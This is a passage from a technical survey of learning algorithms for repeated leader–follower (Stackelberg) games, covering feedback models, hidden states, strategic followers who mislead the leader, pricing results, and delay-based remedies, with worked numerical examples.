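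Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore look for a local equilibrium, a commitment that no small change would improve much. Their algorithm moves the average a little at a time, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the accuracy required. A local equilibrium can be much worse for the leader than the best commitment. In state 0, a leader who starts at 0.8 and makes small improvements ends up playing D1 with certainty, earning 2 instead of 11/3. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a local equilibrium gives the leader the same payoff as the best commitment in standard security games, but the running example does not have that structure.

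### Seeing types or seeing only actions

When a new follower arrives each round, the main question is whether the leader learns the follower's type afterwards (type feedback) or sees only the follower's action (action feedback). Personnat and colleagues compare the two for a leader who knows the payoff tables of every type but not how common each type is. In their setting, followers are myopic and several may respond at once.

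Under type feedback, the leader sees the follower's type after each round and knows how that type would have replied to any other commitment. It can therefore work out what each commitment would have earned, and never has to try one just to learn about it. Under action feedback, it learns only about the commitments it tries. Personnat and colleagues' algorithm for this case treats each best-response region as an option to test and optimistically rates each one by the highest payoff consistent with the data so far.

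Their regret bounds all grow as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but the multipliers differ. For a leader with two actions and ten followers who each have three types and two actions, the formulas give these multipliers, ignoring constants:

| | Multiplier of √T |
|---|---|
| Upper bound with type feedback | 1.4 |
| Upper bound with action feedback | 170 |
| Lower bound, whichever the leader sees | 1.4 |

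Type feedback is therefore nearly as good as it can be. The gap between 1.4 and 170 makes it unclear how much a leader loses by seeing only actions.

The optimistic algorithm does not carry over directly to the running example. In Personnat and colleagues' model, the leader's payoff depends on the actions but not on the followers' types, so the leader learns a commitment's value by playing it and watching the replies. In the running example, the payoff from D1 depends on the hidden state, and playing D1 reveals nothing about that state. Suppose the leader has estimated from its data that p is between 0.56 and 0.76. Over that range, D1 is worth at most 2.76 and the mixture at most 2.73, so an optimistic leader switches to D1 and stops learning. If p is 0.56, it then loses 0.17 per round forever. To be safe, the leader should keep mixing until its whole range for p lies above 5/8.

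*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) adds a public signal that both players see before the leader commits and that may help predict the follower's type. The leader again knows every type's payoffs and learns the type after each round. The goal is harder because the leader is compared with one who can predict each follower's type from the signal, instead of one who plays the same commitment every time.

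Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs. The two kinds of feedback then lead to completely different results.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common types of follower. One plays A2 when the probability of D1 is at least a, and the other plays A2 when that probability is at most a + 0.01. The leader earns 1 from A2 and nothing from A1. Every follower plays A2 when the probability of D1 is between a and a + 0.01, and half do otherwise.

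A leader who sees only actions gets the same evidence from every commitment outside the window, so it can't tell from a failed try whether the window is higher or lower. With 100 possible windows, it has to try about 50 on average, and each further decimal place in *a* multiplies that number by ten. If the leader also sees the types, it can tell from every reply which way to go, so seven rounds are enough to find the right window. Each further decimal place adds only three or four rounds.

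Bollini and colleagues' negative result for action feedback rests on the same idea. For payoffs that take L bits each to write down, they construct about 2 to the power 2L games that look identical unless the leader happens to commit to a strategy in a tiny region, which is in a different place in each game. Any algorithm has regret of order 2 to the power 2L in some game, even with only a handful of actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs, this is about 2 to the power 64. They state in their abstract that no-regret learning is unattainable under action feedback, but their theorem covers games that last about 2 to the power 2L rounds. It does not rule out learning over much longer horizons, though horizons that long are of no practical use.

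The result is also a worst-case result. In the running example with unknown payoffs, followers in state 1 always play A1 and followers in state 0 switch from A2 to A1 at 2/3, so the leader can infer from a single A2 that it is below the threshold. If the two states are equally likely, a leader below the threshold would see five A1 replies in a row only about 3% of the time. A leader who sees only actions can therefore still use binary search, with a few rounds for each step.

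With type feedback, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It runs in epochs, each with a tolerance ε.

1. The leader plays about 1/ε² rounds to estimate how common each type is, and sets aside types with a share below about ε.
2. It maps the best-response regions of the remaining types, but only among the commitments it has not yet discarded.
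3. It discards every commitment that its estimates show to be clearly worse than the best, then halves ε.

The leader can ignore a rare type because, with payoffs between 0 and 1, a type that appears once in 1,000 rounds can change its average payoff by at most 0.001. Mapping that type's regions would also take a very long time, since the leader would see only one of its responses every 1,000 rounds. Each epoch is about four times as long as the one before, and the leader loses about half as much per round, so the loss per epoch doubles. The last epoch therefore accounts for about half of the total loss, and the regret is of order √T. The factor multiplying √T is polynomial in the size of the game only if the number of leader actions is fixed.

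### When the state carries over

In the games with type or action feedback, one round affects the next only through what the leader learns, whereas in the hidden-state game the state also carries over.

*No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with a state that carries over between rounds, but the leader is the one who sees it. In its example, a park ranger decides each month where to patrol, and the state might include the remaining budget and whether the rhinos are in their mating season. The state affects the ranger's payoffs and options but not the poacher's payoffs, and the poacher is myopic. The ranger doesn't know how much the poacher values each outcome, but does know that this value is a weighted sum of d known features, so the ranger has to learn d weights.

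After each reply, the leader rules out all weights under which another reply would have been better. It then plans backwards through the year using the most favourable weights that remain, but counts on a reply only if the follower would prefer it by a margin ε. This margin lowers the leader's payoff in every round, as playing slightly below 2/3 does in the running example. But it also ensures that any unexpected reply rules out a sizeable set of weights, so the leader can make at most (2/ε)^(d−1) wrong predictions. Balancing the loss from the margin against the loss from wrong predictions gives an ε of order T^(−1/d) and a regret of order T^(1−1/d).

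| Features | Growth of regret | T^(1−1/d) for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | √T | 100 |
| 4 | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| 10 | T^(9/10) | about 4,000 |

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, because the poacher behaves the same way in every state. This advantage disappears when the state affects the follower's payoffs.

Optimistic planning can also lose a lot while searching. In state 0, a leader that starts at 0.99, hoping it will still lead to A2, and goes down by 0.01 after every A1 makes 33 mistakes before it reaches 0.66. It loses about 61, compared with 6.1 when searching by halving.

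*The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (Hu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to the hidden-state game. The leader sees a state that carries over from step to step, but faces a new myopic follower with a private type at each step. Besides the state, the leader sees only its own reward and a signal that the follower can distort, not the follower's type or action. In one of the paper's examples, shareholders set a chief executive's pay and see how the company is doing, but not how hard the executive works.

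Learning is difficult because the hidden type affects both the signal and the reward. A diligent executive improves the company's results and also its morale, which the shareholders cannot see. If the shareholders compare good years with bad ones, they will credit the results with the benefits of better morale. The pay they set does not depend on the executive's type, so they can use changes in pay to separate the two effects. Economists call pay used in this way an instrumental variable. Hu and colleagues prove that the leader can come within ε of its best policy with on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate.

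In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the follower plans several steps ahead. The leader sees every state, action and next state and knows the true transition probabilities, but not what the follower believes about them. It can learn these beliefs only from the follower's choices, because the state follows the true probabilities whatever the follower believes. The leader therefore compares those choices with a finite list of candidate models.

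*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a farsighted follower and a leader who sees only its own rewards and the type the follower reports, which may be false. The regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the follower's type is drawn afresh at random in every round.

| | What the leader sees | Follower | What is hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnat and colleagues | types, or only actions | myopic | a new type each round | regret √T |
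| Bollini and colleagues | types and actions | myopic | a new type each round, with unknown payoffs | regret √T |
| Bollini and colleagues | only actions | myopic | a new type each round, with unknown payoffs | regret exponential in the payoff bits |
| Lauffer and colleagues | state, actions, rewards | myopic | fixed payoffs | regret T^(1−1/d) |
| Hu and colleagues | state, distorted signal, rewards | myopic | a new type each step | 1/ε² samples |
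| Wu and colleagues | rewards, reported types | farsighted | a new type each round, with unknown payoffs | regret √T |

None of the results in the table covers a hidden state that evolves within one continuing game while the leader sees only actions. The contract-design result for a single hidden type is the closest in one respect, because the type persists, but that type never changes.

In the running example, a leader can learn even in this case if the follower is myopic and the leader knows the payoff tables. Suppose the same follower stays throughout and the state changes with unknown probabilities. While the leader plays the 2/3 mixture, the follower plays A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1, so the leader can infer the state from each action. If the state switches with probability 0.9 each period, the leader can estimate that probability to within about 0.03 by counting the switches over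 100 periods.

The mixture never shows what happens after a follower in state 0 plays A1, because against the mixture that follower plays A2. The leader needs to know this to plan any period in which it plays D1 for certain. It can find out indirectly by playing the mixture, then D1, then the mixture again. Let u₀ and u₁ be the probabilities that the next state is 1 after D1 meets A1 in state 0 and in state 1. Suppose that, under the mixture, state 0 becomes state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 1 stays the same with probability 0.1. Over many repetitions, the share of A1 replies in the third period approaches

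0.1u₀ + 0.9u₁ if the first reply was A2, and 0.9u₀ + 0.1u₁ if it was A1.

The leader can solve these two equations for the two unknowns. If the state under the mixture were a fresh coin toss each period, both shares would equal the average of u₀ and u₁, and the leader could not recover the two values this way. It could recover them by playing D1 twice in a row between the mixtures, unless their average is exactly 1/2. If the average is 1/2, the leader's belief stays at 1/2 whenever it plays D1, so it never needs to know the two values separately.

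The leader cannot learn some transitions from interaction. A myopic follower in state 1 never plays A2 when the leader might play D1, so the leader cannot observe what would happen next if the follower did. The simulator that Mishra and colleagues use can generate this transition because the program can choose the follower's action. A leader facing a myopic follower doesn't need to know this transition.

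The method works because the follower's reply to one commitment reveals the state exactly. With ten hidden states and two follower actions, a reply can only split the states into two groups. The leader would need at least four replies in the worst case to identify the state with certainty, and the state may change in the meantime. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that a single decision-maker who cannot see the state may need exponentially many samples unless the problem has helpful structure. Most positive results assume that the observations contain enough information to recover the state, at least approximately. In the leader–follower game, the leader's own commitment partly determines whether the observations contain enough information.

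Mistakes are also harder to undo in a continuing game. Lauffer and colleagues' game returns to the same starting state at the beginning of every episode, so a bad month of patrols hurts the ranger for at most one year. Without such a reset, a probe may move the game into a state that the leader cannot easily leave, reducing its reward long after it has learned what it wanted to know. The follower also stays in the game, so a farsighted follower has a reason to distort its replies.

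## When the follower acts to mislead the leader

The seven-round search by halving works only if every reply is honest. Suppose again that the state is always 0 and the leader does not know the follower's payoffs, but now the same farsighted follower stays for the whole game. The follower earns more when the leader plays D2, so it wants the leader to believe that it switches to A1 early.

| Follower's replies during the search | Follower's total, discounted at 0.6 | Probability of D1 the leader settles on | Leader's loss per round afterwards |
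|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.09 | 0.664 | 0.003 |
| A1 in round 1, then honest | 2.43 | 0.492 | 0.17 |
| A1 in all seven rounds | 0.85 | 0 | 0.67 |

The single lie lowers the follower's payoff by 0.5 in round 1, but the leader's next try is then 0.25 instead of 0.75, so the follower starts to gain from the lie in round 2. A follower who does not discount gains most by lying throughout. It loses about 4.2 during the search, then gains 1.33 in every later round. In both cases the leader's loss per round never shrinks, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

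An algorithm can have low regret under the usual definition and still suffer this loss. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe a seller who sets prices with a no-regret algorithm for a buyer who accepts only very low ones. The algorithm learns to charge very little. Its guarantee holds, because this buyer would have rejected any higher price, but the seller earns almost nothing. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. They also cite evidence of such behaviour in real search-advertising auctions.

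### The no-learning theorem

Pricing gives the clearest negative result. A seller offers one item per round to the same buyer, who values each item at v. The seller knows the probability distribution of v but not its actual value, and it announces in advance how its prices will depend on the buyer's past choices. According to a folk theorem, meaning a result that circulated before anyone claimed credit for it, the seller can do no better than to charge the best single-round price every time.

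In an example from *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the buyer's value v is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best single-round price is 96, which earns the seller 32 on average. Over two rounds, the seller might start at 96 and drop to 35 if the buyer refuses.

| Seller's plan and the buyer it meets | Expected revenue over two rounds |
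|---|---|
| 96, then 35 after a refusal; myopic buyer | 75.7 |
| 96, then 35 after a refusal; farsighted buyer | 23.3 |
| 96 in both rounds; either buyer | 64 |

A buyer who values the item at 96 gains nothing by buying it at 96, so refusing costs the buyer nothing and saves 61 in the next round.

The proof turns any dynamic pricing plan into a single-round sale. The seller asks the buyer for its value v, works out what a buyer with that value would do under the plan, picks one of the rounds at random and trades on that round's terms. A buyer who reports a false value gets the average payoff from making the choices of a buyer with that value. This can't beat the average payoff from its own best choices, so it reports truthfully. The single-round sale earns the plan's average revenue per round, and Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no single-round sale to one buyer earns more than a fixed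 price.

Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, prove that a fixed price is optimal when the buyer and seller discount the future equally. A "big deal", in which the buyer pays for all the items in the first round or gets none, is also optimal.

The theorem requires the seller and buyer to be equally patient. If the seller discounts at 0.6 and the buyer at 0.9, the big deal earns four times as much as the fixed price, because the seller collects all its money at once. If the buyer is less patient, the best prices depend on past choices, and Vanunts and Drutsa have to find them numerically. The theorem also requires that the buyer's value never change. Albert and colleagues cite 2005 work by the economist Marco Battaglini in which a customer's type changes over time and the best contract is no longer the same every period.

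### When learning from a patient follower pays

Albert and colleagues ask whether other leader–follower games behave like pricing. In their model, the leader has full commitment, the follower's type is fixed, the game lasts T rounds and neither player discounts. They call learning effective if the leader treats two types differently because of their past replies and earns more than it would by repeating its best single-round commitment.

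The running example passes this test even with discounting. Repeating the 2/3 mixture earns 4.53 over two periods at even odds, and the best full commitment earns 5.03.

A small change to the pricing game makes learning profitable. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. Its best single-round commitment mixes prices with an average of 35 and earns 23.3 a round. If it instead starts at 61, stays there if the buyer accepts and drops to the mixture if the buyer refuses, it earns 26.2 a round over two rounds. A buyer with value 96 accepts 61 because refusing would give up 35 and save only 26 in the next round. Learning works here because this buyer loses money by misleading the seller, whereas at a price of 96 it lost nothing. The seller still earns less than the 32 it would get if it could charge 96.

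Albert and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition. At the leader's best single-round commitment, there must be a group of types whose best replies do not overlap with those of the remaining types, and the leader must prefer a different commitment against that group. The leader then repeats the single-round commitment until the last round, when it switches to the other commitment only if the follower has replied like a member of the group every time. A follower of any other type would have to give up some payoff in every earlier round to gain once at the end, so it does not imitate the group if the game is long enough. The construction guarantees only a small improvement, because all the gain comes in one round.

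Albert and colleagues also prove that when the follower's payoffs are random, the probability that the condition fails shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of types. They counted how many of 100 random games with five leader actions met the condition.

| Follower types | 5 follower actions | 10 follower actions | 15 follower actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 56 | 73 |
| 3 | 53 | 85 | 91 |
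| 5 | 71 | 94 | 98 |

They conclude that pricing is an anomaly. But random payoffs are weak evidence about real games, because pricing and many security problems have a lot of structure.

The condition isn't necessary either. It fails in the running example at even odds, because the state 0 follower is indifferent at q = 2/3 and one of its best replies is A1, the state 1 follower's reply. Albert and colleagues also write that learning cannot benefit a leader who has a dominant action. That is wrong for a leader who can commit. D1 is dominant in both of Vasal's tables, and the plan worth 5.03 still uses what the leader learns.

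### Telling learning apart from promising

A dynamic policy can raise the leader's payoff even if the leader learns nothing useful, because it can promise future rewards. Albert and colleagues' main worked example has two equally likely types and two rounds. The best policy gives the leader 5 3/8 a round, compared with 5 1/6 for the best fixed commitment. In round 1, one type chooses an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the leader's from 5 to 7, because the leader has promised to make up the loss in round 2. Albert and colleagues credit both learning and commitment for the improvement, but the promise accounts for all of it. The leader gets 5 from the other type whatever it does, so it would gain nothing from knowing the type in advance.

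In another of their examples, the gain does come from learning. The leader earns 1 when its action matches the follower's. In a single round, each follower type prefers one action whatever the leader does. That action gives the follower 1 if the leader doesn't match it and 0.5 if the leader does, while the other action gives it 0. The leader earns 1/2 a round with a fixed commitment and would earn 1 if it knew the follower's type.

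Albert and colleagues' policy starts with action 0 and switches to action 1 for good once the follower has played action 1. In games longer than two rounds, the type that prefers action 0 gains by lying, contrary to their claim that both types reply honestly. It can play action 1 once, giving up 0.5, and then earn 1 instead of 0.5 in every later round. A policy that copies the follower's last action fixes the example. The follower then has no reason to lie, because a lie loses it 0.5 in the current round and gains it 0.5 in the next. If ties are broken in the leader's favour, the leader earns the T − 1/2 that Albert and colleagues report.

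### Computing the best policy

The policy must give a probability for each leader action after every possible sequence of follower replies. With ten leader actions, five follower actions and five rounds, that makes 7,810 probabilities. Computing them is awkward because the policy affects how each type replies, and those replies determine which sequences occur. Albert and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 record which action each type takes in each round, and constraints ensure that no other sequence of actions would give that type a higher payoff.

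The program's size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they also test two restricted policies, one that uses only the replies from the first three rounds and one that uses only the latest reply. The table gives the leader's average payoff per round in random games with ten leader actions, five follower actions and two types, followed by the computing time in seconds.

| Rounds | Best policy | First three replies only | Latest reply only |
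|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 (2) | 0.93 (2) | 0.93 (2) |
| 3 | 0.95 (91) | 0.95 (90) | 0.94 (8) |
| 4 | 0.96 (3,683) | 0.96 (3,662) | 0.95 (73) |
| 5 | no answer in 3 hours | 0.96 (4,645) | 0.95 (2,181) |
| 7 | no answer in 3 hours | 0.96 (4,480) | no answer in 3 hours |

A single round yields 0.90, so most of the gain arrives within three or four rounds. The results for four or more rounds come from only ten games. In a small security game with two targets, the best policy's average rises from 0.5 in one round to 0.588 over five, and in a version of the game of chicken it rises from 0.17 to 0.61. Albert and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiments how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from promises.

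Their result is about the leader's average payoff over a known distribution of types. They contrast it with earlier work by Balseiro and co-authors, in which a leader who maximizes her worst-case payoff does as well with a fixed mechanism as with a dynamic one.

### What the follower wants the leader to believe

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the leader's loss depends on how much the follower lies. In their game, the two players together try to supply an amount ζ, which never changes and which only the follower knows. The leader supplies u and the follower supplies v. Each player wants its own cost to be low:

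leader's cost = (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

follower's cost = (ζ − u − v)² + v²

The follower pays for its own effort but not for the leader's, so it would like the leader to do the work.

The leader commits to the rule u = av + kz for reacting to the follower's action v, where z is the leader's current estimate of ζ. With β = 3/2, Güçlü and colleagues' rule becomes u = (z − v)/3. If the estimate is right, the follower's best reply is v = 4ζ/13 and the leader supplies u = 3ζ/13, the amounts the leader would choose if it controlled both players.

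Putting the rule into the follower's cost gives (ζ − z/3 − 2v/3)² + v². If the leader's estimate is 3ζ, the follower can set v to zero and pay nothing, because the leader then supplies all of ζ. For any other estimate, the follower's myopic reply is (6ζ − 2z)/13. If it deviates from that reply by m, its cost is

(13/9) m² + (1/13)(z − 3ζ)²

plus a constant for noise. The follower therefore weighs the cost of deviating now against the benefit of pushing the estimate towards 3ζ. With ζ = 1, a correct estimate costs the follower 0.31 and the leader 0.46. An estimate of 3 costs the follower nothing and the leader 2. For other values of β the preferred estimate changes, but it never equals the truth unless ζ is zero.

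### The manipulation budget

The leader sees each action with random noise added. The follower knows the leader's learning rule and has a budget C, which limits its expected total deviation cost, the first term above summed over all T periods. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the best learning rule's worst-case regret, measured against a leader who knows ζ, grows at the rate

max(log T, min(C, T))

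Over 10,000 periods, and ignoring constants, this is about 9 for a myopic follower, 100 for a follower with a budget of 100, and 10,000 for a follower with a budget of 10,000 or more. With no manipulation, the squared error of the estimate after t observations is about 1/t, and these errors sum to about log T. The leader doesn't have to give up any payoff to probe the follower in this game, because the follower's action depends on ζ whatever estimate the leader is using.

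Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) studied the same game in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, with a leader who explores for a while and then fixes its estimate. According to Güçlü and colleagues, the leader's regret is of order √T if the follower is myopic, but a non-myopic follower may do best by forcing linear regret. The budget result covers the cases between these two.

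The lower bound comes from a follower's ability to imitate a nearby type. Suppose β = 3/2 and the leader could learn ζ accurately whether it is 1 or 1.1. A follower with ζ = 1 can add 0.046 to its myopic reply in every period, and the leader then sees exactly what it would see from a myopic follower with ζ = 1.1. This deviation makes the follower worse off by 0.003 a period, but it also moves the leader's estimate to 1.1, which makes the follower better off by 0.030 a period. The follower will therefore imitate the other type, which contradicts the assumption that the leader learns ζ = 1 accurately.

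In general, a follower that imitates a type at distance g loses an amount proportional to g² per period and gains an amount proportional to g, so small lies always benefit it. The budget limits g to about √(C/T). A leader whose estimate is wrong by g in every period loses about g²T in total, which is C. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the bound also holds for followers who are not perfectly rational and miss their lowest cost by a small fixed amount per period.

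A simple learning rule achieves this rate without the leader knowing C. With β = 3/2, the leader turns each observed action Y into a guess (13Y + 2z)/6, averages all its guesses, and limits the average to the range of possible values of ζ. One lie moves the average in period t by an amount proportional to 1/t, so its effect fades. Güçlü and colleagues show that the squared errors caused by lies add up to at most a constant times the total squared deviation.

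Averaging cannot protect the leader from a follower with no effective limit on its exaggeration. If ζ = 1 and the follower exaggerates by the same amount in every period, it does best with an amount of about 0.18. The leader's estimate then settles near 1.4, the follower's cost falls from 0.31 to 0.25, and the leader loses about 0.09 per period indefinitely. The follower can do even better by exaggerating most at the start, because every later average includes its early actions.

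Manipulation can also help the leader, if the leader's learning rule is poor. In Güçlü and colleagues' example, the leader bases its estimate on the last action alone and leaves out the scaling that would make the estimate correct on average. With β = 3/2, its estimate averages 0.46ζ. The follower pushes the estimate up towards 3ζ, which at first also moves it towards the true value. This lowers the leader's long-run regret per period only slightly, from 0.1461 to 0.1457 at best. Once the budget exceeds about 0.0012 a period, manipulation hurts the leader. With β = 2, it hurts from the start. A leader using the averaging rule would have no bias for the follower to correct.

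Linear regret here is consistent with Albert and colleagues' positive result because the two results measure regret against different benchmarks. Güçlü and colleagues compare the leader with one who knows ζ, while Albert and colleagues compare it with one who repeats a single commitment. A leader can beat the repeated commitment in every round and still fall short of the informed leader by a fixed amount each time. Güçlü and colleagues also fix the form of the leader's reaction rule, so their lower bound does not cover a leader who could promise rewards for honest replies.

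### Followers who discount the future

A follower that lies gives up some payoff now to gain more later, so lying is worth less to an impatient follower. Amin and colleagues measure the buyer's patience by its horizon, the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. For a long game with discount factor γ, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 rounds at γ = 0.9. They prove that for any pricing algorithm there is a buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least a twelfth of this horizon. If the buyer does not discount, its horizon is the whole game, so this regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

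If the buyer does discount, a seller who starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a small percentage after every refusal has regret of order √T times the horizon. The small steps make lying unattractive, since the buyer has to refuse many times to bring the price down much. For a buyer whose value changes randomly from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller test each price over a long block of rounds before choosing one, because a lying buyer loses more when the tests are longer. For buyers with a fixed value, the later *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports algorithms with regret of order log log T, which is about 2 for 10,000 rounds, and no algorithm can improve on this order.

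These results assume that the follower is less patient than the leader, since the leader's regret counts all rounds equally. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption for online advertising, where an advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its product, while the website can wait for its money. Albert and colleagues regard it as a restriction on the follower's strategic power. The assumption fits a burglar who may be caught or move away better than a company with a long-term contract.

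### Delaying what the leader learns

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from pricing to other leader–follower games. The leader waits D rounds before acting on any reply. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the follower can gain after that delay is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to it now. If this is below ε, the follower never chooses an action that gives up more than ε in current payoff. The leader can then use a learning method designed for myopic followers, if the method tolerates small errors. The paper sets D to H log(H/ε), where H is the follower's horizon.

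| Follower's discount factor | Horizon H | Delay for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 14 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 rounds |

In the search by halving, payoffs go up to 2, and a delay of 11 rounds ensures that a follower with discount factor 0.6 never gives up more than 0.03 to mislead the leader. The follower then lies only when the probability of D1 is within 0.01 of 2/3. The leader can create this delay by playing each trial commitment for 11 rounds and using only the first reply. Five trials bring the probability of D1 to 0.656, with a total loss of about 45, and the leader then loses 0.01 a round. Without the delay, the follower's single lie in round 1 makes the leader lose 0.17 a round forever, so the delay leaves the leader better off overall after about 280 rounds.

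Errors near the threshold are harder to handle when the leader has many actions, because the follower may respond dishonestly anywhere along the borders between its best-response regions. For security games with n targets, Haghtalab and colleagues show that the leader can search for a single point instead of mapping every region. The leader's best strategy, among those that waste no protection on targets the attacker ignores, is also the one that leaves the attacker worst off. Against a myopic attacker, the search takes a number of questions roughly proportional to n, while the best earlier method needed n³. Against a discounting attacker, regret is about n times the sum of log T and the horizon. If the leader doesn't know the discount factor, it can run several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays and combine what they learn.

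Wu and colleagues use the same delay to make their farsighted follower reply almost myopically, and they too measure strategic regret.

Delay works well for learning things that stay fixed, such as the follower's payoffs or the probabilities with which the state changes, but badly for learning the current state, because that information goes out of date. In the switching game, a leader who finds out that the state was 1 eleven periods ago assigns probability 0.46 to the state being 1 now.

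### Committing to the learning rule

All these remedies require the leader to announce how it will learn and then keep to it. A promise to wait is also tempting to break, because the leader would like to act on a reply as soon as it sees it. If the follower expects the leader to break its promise, it will go back to lying. Economists call the resulting behaviour the ratchet effect. Albert and colleagues give the standard example, in which a worker or firm deliberately produces less than it could because good results would bring a more demanding schedule later.

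Haghtalab and colleagues describe the delay as a screen run by a third party, who holds back the follower's actions and releases them to the leader later. Such an intermediary would be useful in practice if the follower doubted that the leader would wait. The leader cannot respond early to actions it has not received, so the follower has to trust only the intermediary.
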